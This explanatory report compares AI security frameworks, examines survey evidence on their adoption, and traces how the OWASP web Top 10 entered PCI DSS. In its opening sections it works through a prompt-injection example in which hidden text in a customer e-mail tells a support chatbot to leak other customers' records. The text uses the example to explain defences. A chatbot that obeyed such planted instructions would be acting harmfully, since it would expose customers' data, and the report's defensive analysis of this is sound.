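# The adoption of AI security frameworks and the crosswalks among them

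## What AI security frameworks are and what it means to adopt one

An AI security framework is a published document that organizes the threats to AI systems, the measures against them, or the process for managing them. Nonprofit foundations, government agencies, international standards bodies and software companies all write them, and an organization that builds or buys AI systems can usually choose freely among dozens. Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025), in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, judged that the best-known ones each cover "only slices" of the subject, though they were introducing a rival framework from their employer, the networking company Cisco. Because the frameworks overlap, publishers also issue crosswalks, which are tables that match the items of one framework to those of another.

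The documents differ in kind, which is easier to see with an example. Suppose a company uses a chatbot to handle its customer-support e-mail. The chatbot runs on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on huge amounts of text to respond to text with text. It reads each incoming e-mail, looks up the customer's account and drafts a reply. In simple cases, it also sends the reply and issues a refund on its own. An e-mail arrives complaining about a late parcel. Below the complaint, a sentence in white letters on a white background instructs the chatbot to attach the records of the last ten customers to its reply.

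That sentence is a prompt injection, which is text placed in an AI model's input that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. The attack works because the company's instructions, the customer's complaint and the stranger's hidden sentence all reach the model as text, and the model cannot reliably tell which words carry authority. MITRE's *LLM Prompt Injection* separates direct injection, where attackers type the instructions into the model themselves, from indirect injection, where the model picks them up from another source during its normal work. The mailbox attack is indirect, and MITRE's *Indirect* adds that such prompts may be invisible to the user. The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man lists e-mails and support tickets among the usual places where these prompts are hidden. The support chatbot can access valuable data and take actions, and the Centre warns that either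 ability increases the damage.

Even this basic term has no single definition. OWASP, the foundation behind the best-known list of LLM risks, also applies it to input from a legitimate user that changes the model's behavior in ways the developer did not intend, which can include accidents. Work on a common vocabulary continues. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026), written for the US standards agency NIST, sets out a new draft taxonomy of attacks, which opened for public comment in November.

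### Six documents and one chatbot

A developer on the project would probably start with the Top 10 for LLM Applications, a risk list, meaning a short ranked list of kinds of weakness. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit, released the latest edition in August 2026 and credits it to hundreds of AI security experts (OWASP, 2026). SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reported that prompt injection ranks first, ahead of sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency. All three apply to the mailbox. Excessive agency means that a model has more functions, permissions or independence than its job needs. For example, a support chatbot that can open any customer's record has too many permissions, even before anyone attacks it.

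OWASP's main advice on prompt injection, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, is to assume that attackers will eventually get past the model's instructions, and to restrict what the model may do and where its output may go. For the mailbox, that could mean letting the chatbot open only the record of the customer who wrote, and holding every refund until a person approves it. OWASP ranks prompt injection first based on expert judgment, and concedes that it would not make the top ten on recorded incidents alone. It attributes this to companies working hard to prevent such attacks, so that few clear-cut cases reach a public database. That may well be right, but there would also be few recorded cases if experts were overrating the threat.

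MITRE, an American nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government, approaches the same e-mail from the attacker's side. Its ATLAS is a knowledge base of attacker techniques, drawn from real attacks and from demonstrations by red teams, groups that attack a system with its owner's permission. MITRE modeled it on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of conventional intrusions. ATLAS lists prompt injection as technique AML.T0051, which MITRE describes as a possible way in, from which the attacker carries out further steps. A security team would use the entry to think through what comes after the hidden sentence succeeds, and could also rehearse the attack. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes test scenarios for prompt injection against an organization's chatbot, with code that lets the tester choose the model. Microsoft,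 JPMorganChase and Siemens were among the companies that contributed to that phase. MITRE has since moved ATLAS to monthly releases.

A risk-management process determines who decides whether the chatbot goes live. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes one such framework, the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF). NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides the work into four functions, called Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Under Govern, the company would list the chatbot in an inventory of its AI systems and decide which executives are responsible for it. Under Map, it would record what the chatbot is for, whom it could harm and which components come from outside suppliers. Security testing falls under Measure, where the one-line subcategory 2.7 has the organization evaluate and document the system's security and resilience. Under Manage, the company would decide whether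 to deploy the chatbot and make sure that someone can switch it off if it misbehaves. NIST leaves the company to decide how many hostile e-mails to try and how many successful attacks to tolerate. NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) presents the framework as voluntary and suited to every sector, and the agency is now revising it.

A company that wants more specific instructions can use a control catalogue. A control is a specific measure that reduces a risk, such as limiting which tools an AI agent may call, and a catalogue is a long list of controls that an assessor can check an organization against. The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a nonprofit, publishes one for AI. It has 247 control objectives in 18 domains, which range from the physical security of data centers to the protection of the model itself (Bregkou, 2026, *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*). AIS-15 covers prompt injection by name, and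 AIS-09 is an instruction to "validate, filter, modify or block, as necessary, input against adversarial patterns".

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) gives six shared guidelines for AIS-09, and most of their text covers scope, roles, documentation, periodic review and training. The last recommends testing the filters with simulated attacks. The document's examples of hostile input for application builders are cross-site scripting and SQL injection, two old attacks on websites and databases. Both attacks contain recognizable code, but a polite English sentence in an e-mail does not, so a company could block every example given and still be open to the attack on its mailbox.

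ISO/IEC 42001 is even more general. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published it in 2023 as a standard for AI management systems, which are the policies and routines an organization uses to run its AI work. Red Hat, a software company, likens it to ISO 9001 for quality management and ISO 27001 for information security. In the mailbox example, an auditor would check that the company had assessed the chatbot's risks, made someone responsible for them and followed up. A company that passes can show customers a certificate from an outside assessor stating that it meets the standard. The certificate covers how the company manages AI and doesn't report the results of testing the chatbot itself.

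The European Union's AI Act is a law, so a company within its scope must comply with it. Bregkou summarizes it as imposing AI-specific duties such as transparency, risk assessment and human oversight, and notes that it does not prescribe infrastructure security. For a support chatbot, the most relevant duty is probably transparency, which means customers should know that a machine is answering them. Heavier obligations apply if the law classes the system as high-risk. Voluntary guidance can also influence the law's supporting standards. OWASP's *AI Exchange*, a guide separate from the Top 10, claims to have shaped the draft security standard for the Act.

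| Document | Whom it binds | Smallest unit | Certificate for an organization or system |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications | Nobody | A category of weakness | None |
| MITRE ATLAS | Nobody | A technique or sub-technique | None |
| NIST AI RMF | Nobody | A subcategory, such as Measure 2.7 | None from NIST |
| CSA AI Controls Matrix | Nobody | A control, such as AIS-09 | Yes, after an outside audit |
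| ISO/IEC 42001 | Nobody | A requirement on the management system | Yes, for the management system |
| EU AI Act | Companies within its scope | A legal obligation | For some high-risk systems, from an outside body |

"Nobody" in the table means nobody by default. A customer can make a voluntary framework binding on a supplier by writing it into their purchase contract.

### Five degrees of adoption

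When a company says it "uses" one of these frameworks, the claim can mean at least five things. Its staff may know the framework. The company may cite it in a policy or a brochure. It may align with the framework by organizing its own practices around the framework's categories. An assessor may have checked the company against it. Or the company may routinely run the framework's controls on its important systems. Surveys and sales documents often fail to distinguish these meanings, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the next.

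Knowledge of a framework is the easiest to demonstrate. OWASP (2026) reported more than 10,000 downloads of the new LLM list within 48 hours of its release, which shows that many people wanted to read it. Citing a framework takes slightly more effort but doesn't change the chatbot. The CSA's guidelines, for example, advise companies to incorporate guidance from the OWASP list into their audit policies, which a hurried company could do just by naming the list in a paragraph.

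Alignment ought to mean more, and sometimes does, but the publisher may leave the user to decide how much is enough. NIST writes that the actions in the AI RMF "do not constitute a checklist" and accepts that some organizations will select from among its categories. This flexibility is sensible in a framework written for both hospitals and banks, but it makes a claim to be "aligned with the NIST AI RMF" very hard to disprove. A company that spent a month attacking its own mailbox under Measure 2.7 can honestly make that claim, and so can one that only drew up an inventory and appointed a committee.

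The value of an assessment depends on who carries it out. The CSA's STAR for AI scheme has two levels. At Level 1, a company assesses itself using a 320-item questionnaire and submits the result to a registry. At Level 2, a third party audits the company. The audit is better evidence, but it covers only the systems within an agreed scope at a particular time, so it doesn't cover a chatbot that was outside the scope or went live a month later. The company's own policies can also set the standard it is judged against. Control AIS-09, for example, calls for filtering "according to organisational policies", so a lax policy makes the control easier to meet.

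Running the controls is the only one of the five that the attacker encounters. The e-mail can expose other customers' records only if the chatbot can open them. Running a control also doesn't show that an organization uses a framework, since a careful engineer may have restricted the chatbot's permissions without ever opening one. And a control can run every day and still work poorly, as with a filter that misses half of all hidden instructions.

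### Better security or more paperwork

These distinctions are more than a matter of terminology because it is disputed whether frameworks measurably make their users safer or mainly produce completed checklists.

Supporters say a framework gives developers, lawyers and managers the same set of risks to work through and makes someone responsible for each, so that they fix weaknesses they would otherwise have missed. When the Cloud Security Alliance (2025) launched its matrix, its chief executive, Jim Reavis, said it enables everyone in the AI supply chain to "measurably reduce risk".

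Skeptics argue that people work toward what an assessor will inspect, and that much of this is documents. In their view, a company can accumulate policies, training records and certificates while its AI system remains just as vulnerable to a malicious instruction hidden in an e-mail.

The publishers have not settled whether their frameworks are effective. NIST's *Effectiveness of the AI RMF* (2023) lists expected benefits for users, such as clearer documentation, explicit decisions about whether to deploy, and a greater capacity for testing. These are nearly all improvements in how an organization works, which may or may not make its systems harder to attack. NIST leaves evaluating the framework's effectiveness, including any "bottom-line improvements" in AI systems, to future work. Its plan for that work also lists measuring effectiveness as something to develop with program evaluation specialists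 and the framework's users.

The company could test its mailbox chatbot with 200 e-mails containing hidden instructions before it adopts a framework and 200 comparable ones afterwards, then compare the attack success rate, the share of test attacks that achieve their goal. If the rate fell from 40 percent to 5 percent, the company would still have to rule out that the improvement came from a better model its supplier had shipped in between. Comparing companies is harder, because those that adopt frameworks may already have had larger security teams and more cautious managers. This selection effect could make a useless framework look effective, because observers would mistake a difference that existed before adoption for a result of it.

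## What surveys show about who uses which framework

Nearly all the evidence about who uses AI security frameworks comes from surveys, most of them by organizations that sell security products, audits, training or advice. Taken at face value, the surveys suggest that between a third and a half of the larger organizations working with AI would claim some connection with the NIST AI RMF, and about a third with ISO/IEC 42001. They contain very little about the OWASP lists or MITRE ATLAS.

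### Influence, alignment and training

*Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the yearly AI Index from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, has the figures with the widest geographic reach. Thirty-six percent of organizations said ISO/IEC 42001 influenced their decisions about responsible AI, and 33 percent named the NIST AI RMF. More named two European laws, the General Data Protection Regulation (60 percent) and the AI Act (43 percent).

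Stanford HAI ran the survey with the consulting firm McKinsey. According to McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026), about 500 organizations took part in December 2025 and January 2026, none of them answering from China. Respondents were responsible for AI governance, risk or investment, or expert in them. In the previous round, described in McKinsey's *Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust Maturity Survey*, the firm polled more than 750 leaders in 38 countries but did not yet offer either framework as an answer, so the two rounds cannot show a trend in their use. With 500 respondents, each figure has a sampling error of about four points, so the order of the two frameworks means little.

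"Influence" is also vague. A company could name ISO/IEC 42001 because it is certified to the standard or because a consultant once mentioned it. Twenty-one percent named a US presidential executive order on AI, slightly more than the year before, although the best-known one, from the Biden administration, was revoked in early 2025. Some respondents may have meant a later order.

AuditBoard's *From blueprint to reality* gives a higher figure for the NIST framework, with 49 percent of organizations "aligning" with it. AuditBoard, which sells audit and compliance software, commissioned the research firm Panterra Group to poll 412 people in the United States, Canada, Germany and the United Kingdom in June 2025. All of them worked at companies with at least 250 employees and $100 million in annual revenue, and had a say in buying compliance software. AuditBoard does not print the wording of the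 question. It acknowledges that stating a margin of error would be "technically impossible and improper", since nobody knows how closely the online panel resembles the wider population.

AuditBoard's *Benchmarking AI governance* (2025) takes the 49 percent of organizations aligning with the NIST framework as a sign that organizations are gravitating toward it as a "de facto standard". The other answers in the poll suggest that much of this alignment is superficial. Only 25 percent of organizations had a fully implemented AI governance program, and only 23 percent enforced access controls on their AI systems. Even if every organization with access controls was also aligning with the NIST framework, 26 percent of the sample, or more than half of the aligners, would be doing so without them.

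Gradient Flow (2025), which publishes an AI newsletter, asked 351 people between February and May 2025 which laws and standards their companies teach development teams. The NIST AI RMF was the most common answer, but only 30 percent named it. Among technical leaders, such as engineering managers and vice presidents, 40 percent named it and 31 percent named ISO standards such as 42001.

More organizations report aligning with a framework than teaching it to their developers. Differences between the samples surely explain part of the gap, because a third of Gradient Flow's respondents worked at firms with 500 employees or fewer, and AuditBoard excluded most firms of that size. But a single company could also do the first without the second, since its compliance department can map policies to the NIST functions without the developers ever hearing of it.

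The older *Professionalizing Organizational AI Governance Report* (2024), from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, found that 42 percent used the NIST AI RMF to manage AI risk. The 42, 49 and 33 percent figures don't show a rise and fall over time, because they come from different populations answering different questions, about using a framework, aligning with it and being influenced by it.

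### Formal programs in the SANS survey

The SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, asks about AI risk management programs but does not name a framework. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) reports how 536 IT and security practitioners worldwide and a separate group of 57 senior leaders, such as chief information security officers, answered the question "How would you describe your organization's current approach to AI risk management?"

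Thirty-six percent of practitioners said they had a formal AI risk management and compliance program. Another 43 percent said their organization was in the early stages of developing AI governance policies, 11 percent had no program but were evaluating one, 8 percent said AI risk was not a priority for their audit or compliance teams, and 3 percent were unsure. A year earlier, 35 percent had reported a formal program. If the 2025 sample was about as large, the one-point difference is well within sampling error. Over the same year, the share of security teams with a role in governing AI rose from 68 to 76 percent.

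Among the leaders, 50 percent reported a formal program. Bromiley calls the 14-point gap "a real perception difference" on the grounds that both groups saw identical wording. Identical wording rules out one explanation, but it does nothing about chance, and 57 is a small number. For two independent random samples, the standard error of the gap is

√(0.50 × 0.50 / 57 + 0.36 × 0.64 / 536) ≈ 0.069

or 6.9 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 13.6 points, so the 95 percent interval, a range built to capture the true gap in 95 of 100 such surveys, runs from roughly 0 to 28 points. Nearly all of that width comes from the leaders. On its own, the practitioners' figure has a margin of about 4 points and the leaders' figure one of 13.

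The lower end of the interval is fragile too. At least one leader probably skipped the question, since 28 out of 57 would round to 49 percent and 29 to 51, and neither gives the reported 50. If 28 out of 56 reported a program, one changed answer would have been enough to put zero inside the interval.

Even if the gap between leaders' and practitioners' answers is real, it could reflect where they work rather than how they perceive their programs. SANS polled the leaders separately, and Bromiley does not report matching them with practitioners from the same companies. If the leaders tended to work at larger companies, which more often have formal programs, both groups could be describing their employers accurately. Bromiley's view that some programs exist mainly on paper is plausible, but testing it would require answers from leaders and practitioners in the same organizations.

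Bromiley also considers the leaders' answers inconsistent, because 44 percent said their organization was in the early stages of writing AI governance policy and "some are claiming both at once". But 50 and 44 add up to 94, so the two groups need not overlap. The practitioners' answers add up to about 100 percent, which suggests that each person could pick only one. If the leaders could also pick only one, none of them claimed both.

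SANS also found that 54 percent of practitioners named a lack of established frameworks for AI audits as a governance challenge, up from 52 percent in 2025. By the time of the newer survey, ISO/IEC 42001 had been available for more than two years, and auditors were certifying companies against it. Either many security practitioners have not heard of the standard or they do not think it settles how to audit an AI system. SANS's data do not show which, but the first would mean that these practitioners have not reached even the lowest degree of adoption, knowing that the framework exists.

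### Assessments and controls in practice

Few surveys extend to outside assessment. Schellman's *New Report* (2026) draws on an April and May 2026 poll by the research firm Researchscape of 525 professionals at US companies with at least 500 employees and $100 million in revenue. Seventy-four percent believed their organization could pass an AI compliance audit at the time, and 27 percent described their governance program as fully mature. Schellman's headline presents these figures as 74 percent who say they are ready for an audit and 27 percent who "actually are". But both figures are opinions from the same respondents, and no auditor examined their companies.

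Schellman's figures give some reason to doubt respondents' confidence that they would pass an audit. Only 57 percent had a formal AI governance policy, so at least 17 percent of the sample expected to pass without one, although an auditor would normally ask for that document early on.

The best recent evidence on what organizations use to secure AI comes from a survey whose main findings do not cover framework use. *My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report* (Zeltser, 2026) summarizes answers from more than 300 security professionals whom Zeltser and Sounil Yu polled in the summer of 2026. Respondents most often used the general-purpose security tools and processes they already had, followed by features built into AI and cloud services, controls their organizations had built themselves, and finally products made specifically for AI security.

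Counting framework users will miss companies that restrict a chatbot with their ordinary access-management system. It will also include companies that align with a framework in their documents but do not change the chatbot's permissions.

General-purpose tools have gaps, however. Zeltser and Yu found the fewest dedicated controls on the parts that let an AI agent act: the software connecting the model to its tools, the credentials it uses, and the prompts and retrieved content it processes while running, which can include a hidden instruction in an e-mail. Respondents most often named the agents' credentials and this prompt and retrieved content as their main worries. Such gaps are probably to be expected when companies extend tools made for code and servers to a new kind of system.

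Zeltser and Yu sorted the survey answers by the categories of their own framework, the AI Defense Matrix, which is a grid of AI assets and defensive activities. In an open call for participants, Zeltser asked for about five minutes of people's time and promised that their answers would shape the next revision. People who respond to such a call are probably more interested in AI security than most of their colleagues.

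### The missing figures for OWASP and ATLAS

McKinsey offered neither OWASP nor ATLAS as an answer, and Bromiley reports no results for any named framework. One likely reason is that McKinsey and AuditBoard surveyed people in governance, risk and audit, who work mainly with management standards and laws. Lists of weaknesses or attacker techniques are more useful to developers and security testers, and a governance manager may not know whether those colleagues use them.

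The existing survey evidence is weak. Gartner's *OWASP top 10 for LLMs* is a poll on the research firm's community site, where 169 self-selected participants picked the risks on the list that concerned them most. Insecure output handling, which means passing a model's output to other software without checking it, came first at 40 percent. Prompt injection got only 13 percent, although OWASP ranks it first. The participants may well use the list at work, but they could answer the poll without ever having used it.

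Gartner shows the results of a second poll next to it, without giving the question or the number of votes. The NIST AI RMF received 50 percent, and MAESTRO, the Cloud Security Alliance's method for identifying threats to AI agents, received 20 percent. Another 10 percent each went to ATLAS, to an OWASP guide and to Google's security framework. Because the figures are all multiples of ten and add up to 100, they could have come from as few as ten votes, in which case only one person chose ATLAS.

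OWASP counts more than 30,000 members in its generative AI project's community. Like its download figures, this is good evidence of interest but little evidence of use. A more useful survey would ask developers and testers whether they had tested a live system against each category on the list in the past year, and what they changed as a result.

The table sorts the main questions by the degree of adoption that an honest "yes" would establish.

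| Survey | What respondents reported | Result | Degree of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient Flow | Education of development teams on the NIST AI RMF | 30% | Knowing |
| McKinsey, for the AI Index | Influence on responsible AI decisions | ISO/IEC 42001 36%, NIST AI RMF 33% | Knowing, possibly more |
| IAPP | Use of the NIST AI RMF to manage AI risk | 42% | Probably aligning |
| AuditBoard | Aligning with the NIST AI RMF | 49% | Aligning |
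| Schellman | Belief that they could pass an AI audit | 74% | None, since no assessment took place |
| Bromiley | A formal AI risk program | Practitioners 36%, leaders 50% | None for any named framework |
| Zeltser | Means of securing AI | General-purpose tools most common | Running controls, with or without a framework |
| Gartner | Unstated | NIST AI RMF 50%, ATLAS 10% | Unknown |

### Size, sector and region

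The available data suggest that large organizations use frameworks more than small ones. Gradient Flow reports that small companies had 14 percent familiarity with most major standards. That is about 14 of roughly 100 respondents, and even a random sample of that size would leave a range of about 7 to 21 percent. Small firms were also less likely than large ones to have an AI policy (55 against 77 percent) or a person or office in charge of AI governance (36 against 62 percent). Gradient Flow gives two different figures for the share of small firms that monitor their AI systems in production, 9 percent and 29 percent, so neither is reliable.

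A larger survey also found that work on AI governance in general is more common at larger organizations. *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (Fuelle and Sentinella, 2025) analyzes answers that IAPP collected in spring 2024 from more than 670 people in 45 countries and territories. Overall, 77 percent worked at organizations that were working on AI governance. The report gives the mix of organization sizes among those that were working on it and those that were not, so a rate can be calculated for each size. Organizations with fewer than 100 employees made up 5 percent of the first group and 20 percent of the second. Out of every 100 respondents, about 3.9 were therefore at small organizations that were working on AI governance and 4.6 at small organizations that were not, which gives a rate of roughly 45 percent. The same calculation gives more than 90 percent for organizations with over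 80,000 employees.

Hyperproof's *GRC Teams Scale AI Governance* (2026) also reports higher adoption of AI governance standards among larger organizations. Hyperproof, which sells compliance software, attributes this to greater exposure to AI, more suppliers and more complicated systems. Larger budgets are another plausible cause. In the AI Index survey, most organizations with under $1 billion in revenue expected to spend less than $5 million on responsible AI, while 41 percent of those with at least $30 billion expected to spend $25 million or more. A catalogue of 247 controls is also a much heavier burden for a company with two security staff than for a bank with 500.

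Published comparisons of sectors and regions mostly measure general maturity, not the use of named frameworks. McKinsey scores organizations from 1, for basic practices, to 4, for a comprehensive program in full operation. Technology, media and telecommunications companies score highest, along with financial services. Asia-Pacific, excluding China, averages 2.5, Europe 2.3, and North America and Latin America 2.2 each. These differences are small, and the scores are self-reported.

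North America does not lead in McKinsey's maturity scores, but it has many of the larger AI governance teams in Fuelle and Sentinella's sample. Organizations headquartered there employed 65 percent of all respondents and 91 percent of those at organizations with 11 to 20 people working on AI governance. The two surveys are more than a year apart and drew on different people, which may fully explain the difference.

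Location probably affects which framework a company chooses, since NIST is an American agency and ISO an international body. Schellman's survey suggests that location matters for preparing for laws. All its respondents were based in the United States, and 89 percent had taken some action to prepare for US rules, compared with 29 percent for the EU AI Act. AuditBoard polled people in four countries but published no breakdown by country for its 49 percent figure, so readers can't tell whether German companies align with the NIST framework as often as American ones.

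### Sponsors, samples and self-description

Companies that sell compliance software or audits benefit when their surveys make frameworks look important and lead customers to believe they are falling short. Their results tend to do both. AuditBoard found that nearly half of companies align with the NIST framework but only a quarter have finished their governance program, and Schellman found that companies' confidence far exceeded their maturity. Schellman certifies companies against ISO/IEC 42001, so an unready company is a potential client. Pacific AI, which sponsored Gradient Flow's survey, also helped recruit respondents through its own newsletter.

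SANS depends less on any one seller, but the SANS Institute (2026) lists 14 sponsors for its survey, including Google, Microsoft and the security company Wiz. SANS also sells training, and Bromiley recommends treating workforce development as an immediate need. None of this shows that the figures are wrong. Companies plausibly write policies faster than they carry them out, and Bromiley's practitioners, who have nothing to sell, report much the same. The sponsors probably influence the choice of questions and headline results more than the figures themselves.

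Adoption figures can depend on whether a survey includes organizations that don't use AI. SANS included only people whose organizations were using AI or planning to, and Gradient Flow dropped 35 respondents from most of its analysis because their employers had no active interest in generative AI. Fuelle and Sentinella included non-users and found that 77 percent of all organizations were working on AI governance, including close to 90 percent of those already using AI and 30 percent of those not using it. Surveying only AI users would have put the overall figure more than ten points higher, which is fine for describing AI users but overstates adoption among organizations in general.

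The last problem is that respondents are assessing their own work or their employer's. In AuditBoard's poll, 45 percent of organizations were investing in monitoring how their staff use AI, but only 28 percent logged that use. Monitoring is hard without records, so some of the 45 percent were probably describing a plan or a very light form of monitoring. People also overstate what they know. Panterra Group asked candidates for AuditBoard's poll whether they could explain certain terms to a colleague, and included the "CRISM Framework", which does not exist. It excluded everyone who said they could explain it. AuditBoard does not report how many people were excluded, a number that would have given some idea of how often people claim to know a framework they have never seen.

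## How the OWASP web Top 10 became a payment-card requirement

OWASP published its first Top 10 in 2003, twenty years before its first list for LLM applications. The 2003 list covered weaknesses in websites, and nobody had to follow it. By the end of 2004, the rules for every business that handles card payments included it.

Those rules are the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which applies to anyone who stores, processes or transmits cardholder data. Merchants accept the standard, which is not a law, in their contracts with the banks that process their card payments. The PCI Security Standards Council, which the card companies founded, maintains the text but leaves enforcement mainly to the card companies.

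### The wording from 2004 to 2024

The first version of Visa's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2004) required companies, under Requirement 6.5, to develop web software using secure coding guidelines "such as" OWASP's and to review their own code for vulnerabilities. It referred them to OWASP's website for "The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Vulnerabilities" and then listed the ten flaws from OWASP's 2004 list in their original order, numbered 6.5.1 to 6.5.10.

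In *PCI*, a message to a mailing list, van der Stock (2005) welcomed the card standard's explicit mention of the Top 10 with a "Yay!" Van der Stock recalled seeing a draft of the standard while discussing a chapter on credit cards with Visa, but had not realized that the final version was out. The standard also influenced OWASP's own guidance, since van der Stock was editing OWASP's longer development guide to match it.

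The PCI requirement copied OWASP's numbered list, so it went out of date when OWASP updated the Top 10 in 2007. The text that singhshardul (2007) quoted that July in *Application Security* still listed the 2004 flaws. The Council solved this with a note in version 1.2.1, quoted by Coates (2009) in *PCI Requirements Soon Change Per New OWASP Top 10*, that required merchants to use the current OWASP guide whenever OWASP updated it. A draft of the next Top 10 was due that November, and Coates pointed out that the final edition would change what merchants had to do.

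OWASP's contributors could therefore change a contractual duty for merchants around the world by revising an educational document. In its substantial 2010 revision, OWASP began ranking entries by risk and not just by how common they were (OWASP, 2013). That is a sensible way to choose what developers should learn first, but merchants had no particular reason to expect it to change their contractual duties.

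The PCI Security Standards Council loosened the link the same year. Version 2.0 of its standard, *PCI DSS Requirements and Security Assessment Procedures* (2010), required merchants to follow current "industry best practices" and listed OWASP's guide as one of three examples. The Council's *PCI DSS 2.0 and PA-DSS 2.0 Summary of Changes* explained that the change expanded the examples of secure coding standards "to include more than OWASP." The standard's numbered list of flaws no longer matched any OWASP edition, and one of its nine entries covered every vulnerability that the merchant's own process had ranked as high-risk.

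Version 3.2.1 kept this arrangement. Cloudaware's *6.5 Address common coding vulnerabilities in software-development processes* reproduces its wording, which again lists ten numbered flaws and also requires yearly developer training. According to Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report* (2024), this version was in effect from January 2019 to March 2024, longer than any other.

Version 4.0 replaced the flaws with kinds of attack. Under requirement 6.2.4, which WithPCI reproduces from the current version 4.0.1, developers must have methods "defined and in use" to prevent or mitigate common attacks on software written by or for the company. The categories are injection attacks, attacks on data structures, cryptography, business logic and access control, and attacks through any high-risk vulnerability the company has identified. An attack on business logic misuses a feature that works as programmed,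 for example by ordering a negative number of items to get a refund. The requirement doesn't name OWASP, but SC Media reports that version 4.0 cites the Top 10 several times as a reference model.

| Version | Published | Role of OWASP in the requirement | Items listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | December 2004 | Example of guidelines, with a pointer to the Top 10 | 10 flaws |
| 1.2.1 | 2009 | Current OWASP guide compulsory | 10 flaws |
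| 2.0 | October 2010 | One of three examples of best practice | 9 flaws |
| 3.2.1 | May 2018 | One of three examples of best practice | 10 flaws |
| 4.0 and 4.0.1 | 2022 and 2024 | Not named | 6 categories of attack |

### From a citation to a contract term

The first version of Requirement 6.5 required merchants to write code according to guidelines and to review that code. No version required them to test for the Top 10, but SC Media's *Shedding some light on PCI DSS* summarized the original guidance as a clear instruction to test every web-facing application for the OWASP Top 10. This reading probably spread partly because a test is easier to buy and document than a way of writing software.

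Toolmakers then sorted their scanners' findings by the numbered items. Perforce's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) Requirement Enforcement*, a typical example, lists the items of requirement 6.5 and marks whether the company's code scanner enforces each one in C/C++, C# and Java. A buyer who sees "Yes" beside injection flaws knows that the scanner looks for them, but not what share of them it finds. The table covers a 2024 release of the scanner but still uses the 2018 version of the standard.

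Under requirement 6.6 of version 2.0, merchants could protect public-facing web applications by installing a web application firewall, which filters incoming traffic, or by having specialists review the applications at least once a year and after any change. The review could use automated tools, and an assessor could accept a scan as part of the evidence, but the company had to fix every vulnerability and the reviewers then had to check again. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Application Reviews and Web Application Firewalls Clarified* (2008) had already advised companies to confirm that a tool can test for common web flaws before relying on it.

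Requirement 6.5 involved even less testing. The assessor read the company's development procedures, interviewed a sample of developers about secure coding, and checked that the company had processes to keep the listed flaws out. Organizations prepare documents for these inspections. Stanford University IT's *Software Development Secure Coding Guidelines and Training Policy*, for instance, requires developers working on card systems to submit a training checklist every year as evidence that they know secure coding techniques. These rules show what an assessor could accept, but nobody appears to have counted how often assessors checked nothing else.

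Finally, buyers began asking for the list by name. OWASP (2010) had recommended writing security requirements, and the methods for verifying them, into tenders and contracts. For a buyer without a security team, "free of the OWASP Top 10" is a short way to state such requirements. NVISO's *OWASP Top 10 2025* (2026) warns against both requesting and offering a penetration test (an attack on a system by hired testers) "according to the Top 10". NVISO sells penetration tests, so its warning suggests that customers do request them this way. The list is also used outside payments. San José State University's *Standard Web Application Development* requires campus developers to study it, as part of a policy that also covers purchased software.

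### OWASP's position and the gaps in a Top 10 test

According to NVISO, OWASP first presented the Top 10 entries as vulnerabilities that needed fixing immediately, and wanted security professionals to include them in their reviews. But by the 2010 edition, it said the Top 10 "is not an application security program." Its current guidance calls the list primarily an awareness document, and "the bare minimum" for anyone who insists on using it as a coding or testing standard.

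The entries in the OWASP Top 10 are risks, and many risks are hard to test for. OWASP's examples include insecure design, an entry in the 2021 edition, which most forms of testing cannot assess. Another is inadequate logging and monitoring. A scanner can detect that a program keeps no logs, but finding out whether anyone would respond to an alarm requires interviews and records of past incidents. OWASP therefore discourages toolmakers from claiming full coverage of the Top 10, "because it's simply untrue."

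The categories have also grown. NVISO found that half of them now cover more than 30 entries each in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of software flaws. A tester who finds one weakness in such a category still knows little about whether the others are present.

OWASP recommends the Top 10 for awareness and entry-level training, but for code review, penetration testing and tools it prefers its Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS), which contains requirements that a tester can check one by one. The ASVS first appeared in 2008, four years after the card standard cited the Top 10, and arc42's *OWASP Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS)* dates version 5.0.0 to May 2025. The ASVS has hundreds of requirements, which make it a better test but much harder to remember or put in a contract.

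A merchant that tests only for the OWASP Top 10 would miss much of PCI DSS. NetSPI's *Performing Code Reviews to PCI Requirements* compares the standard with an older edition of the Top 10 and finds no entry for the requirement to securely delete certain data once a payment is authorized. The PCI DSS requirements for firewalls and antivirus software fall outside a normal code review.

It could also miss a theft in progress. Modern payment pages load scripts from other companies for advertising, analytics or customer chat, and an attacker who alters one of them can copy card numbers as customers type. Stephen Ward of Source Defense, which sells protection against such attacks, describes them in Verizon's report. One attack on an airline in 2018 affected 380,000 transactions. The Top 10 has an entry on software integrity that arguably covers these attacks, but a scan of the merchant's own code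 can't show what a supplier's script will do later. PCI DSS 4.0 added requirements to inventory, authorize and monitor these scripts.

### Scan results and compliance rates

If two decades of attention to the Top 10 have worked, more applications should now be free of its flaws. Veracode, which sells code scanning, has the longest series of figures. Its *2025 State of Software Security* (2025) reports that the share of applications passing the company's OWASP Top 10 test rose from 23 percent in the first volume of the series to 32 percent in the tenth and 52.3 percent in the fifteenth.

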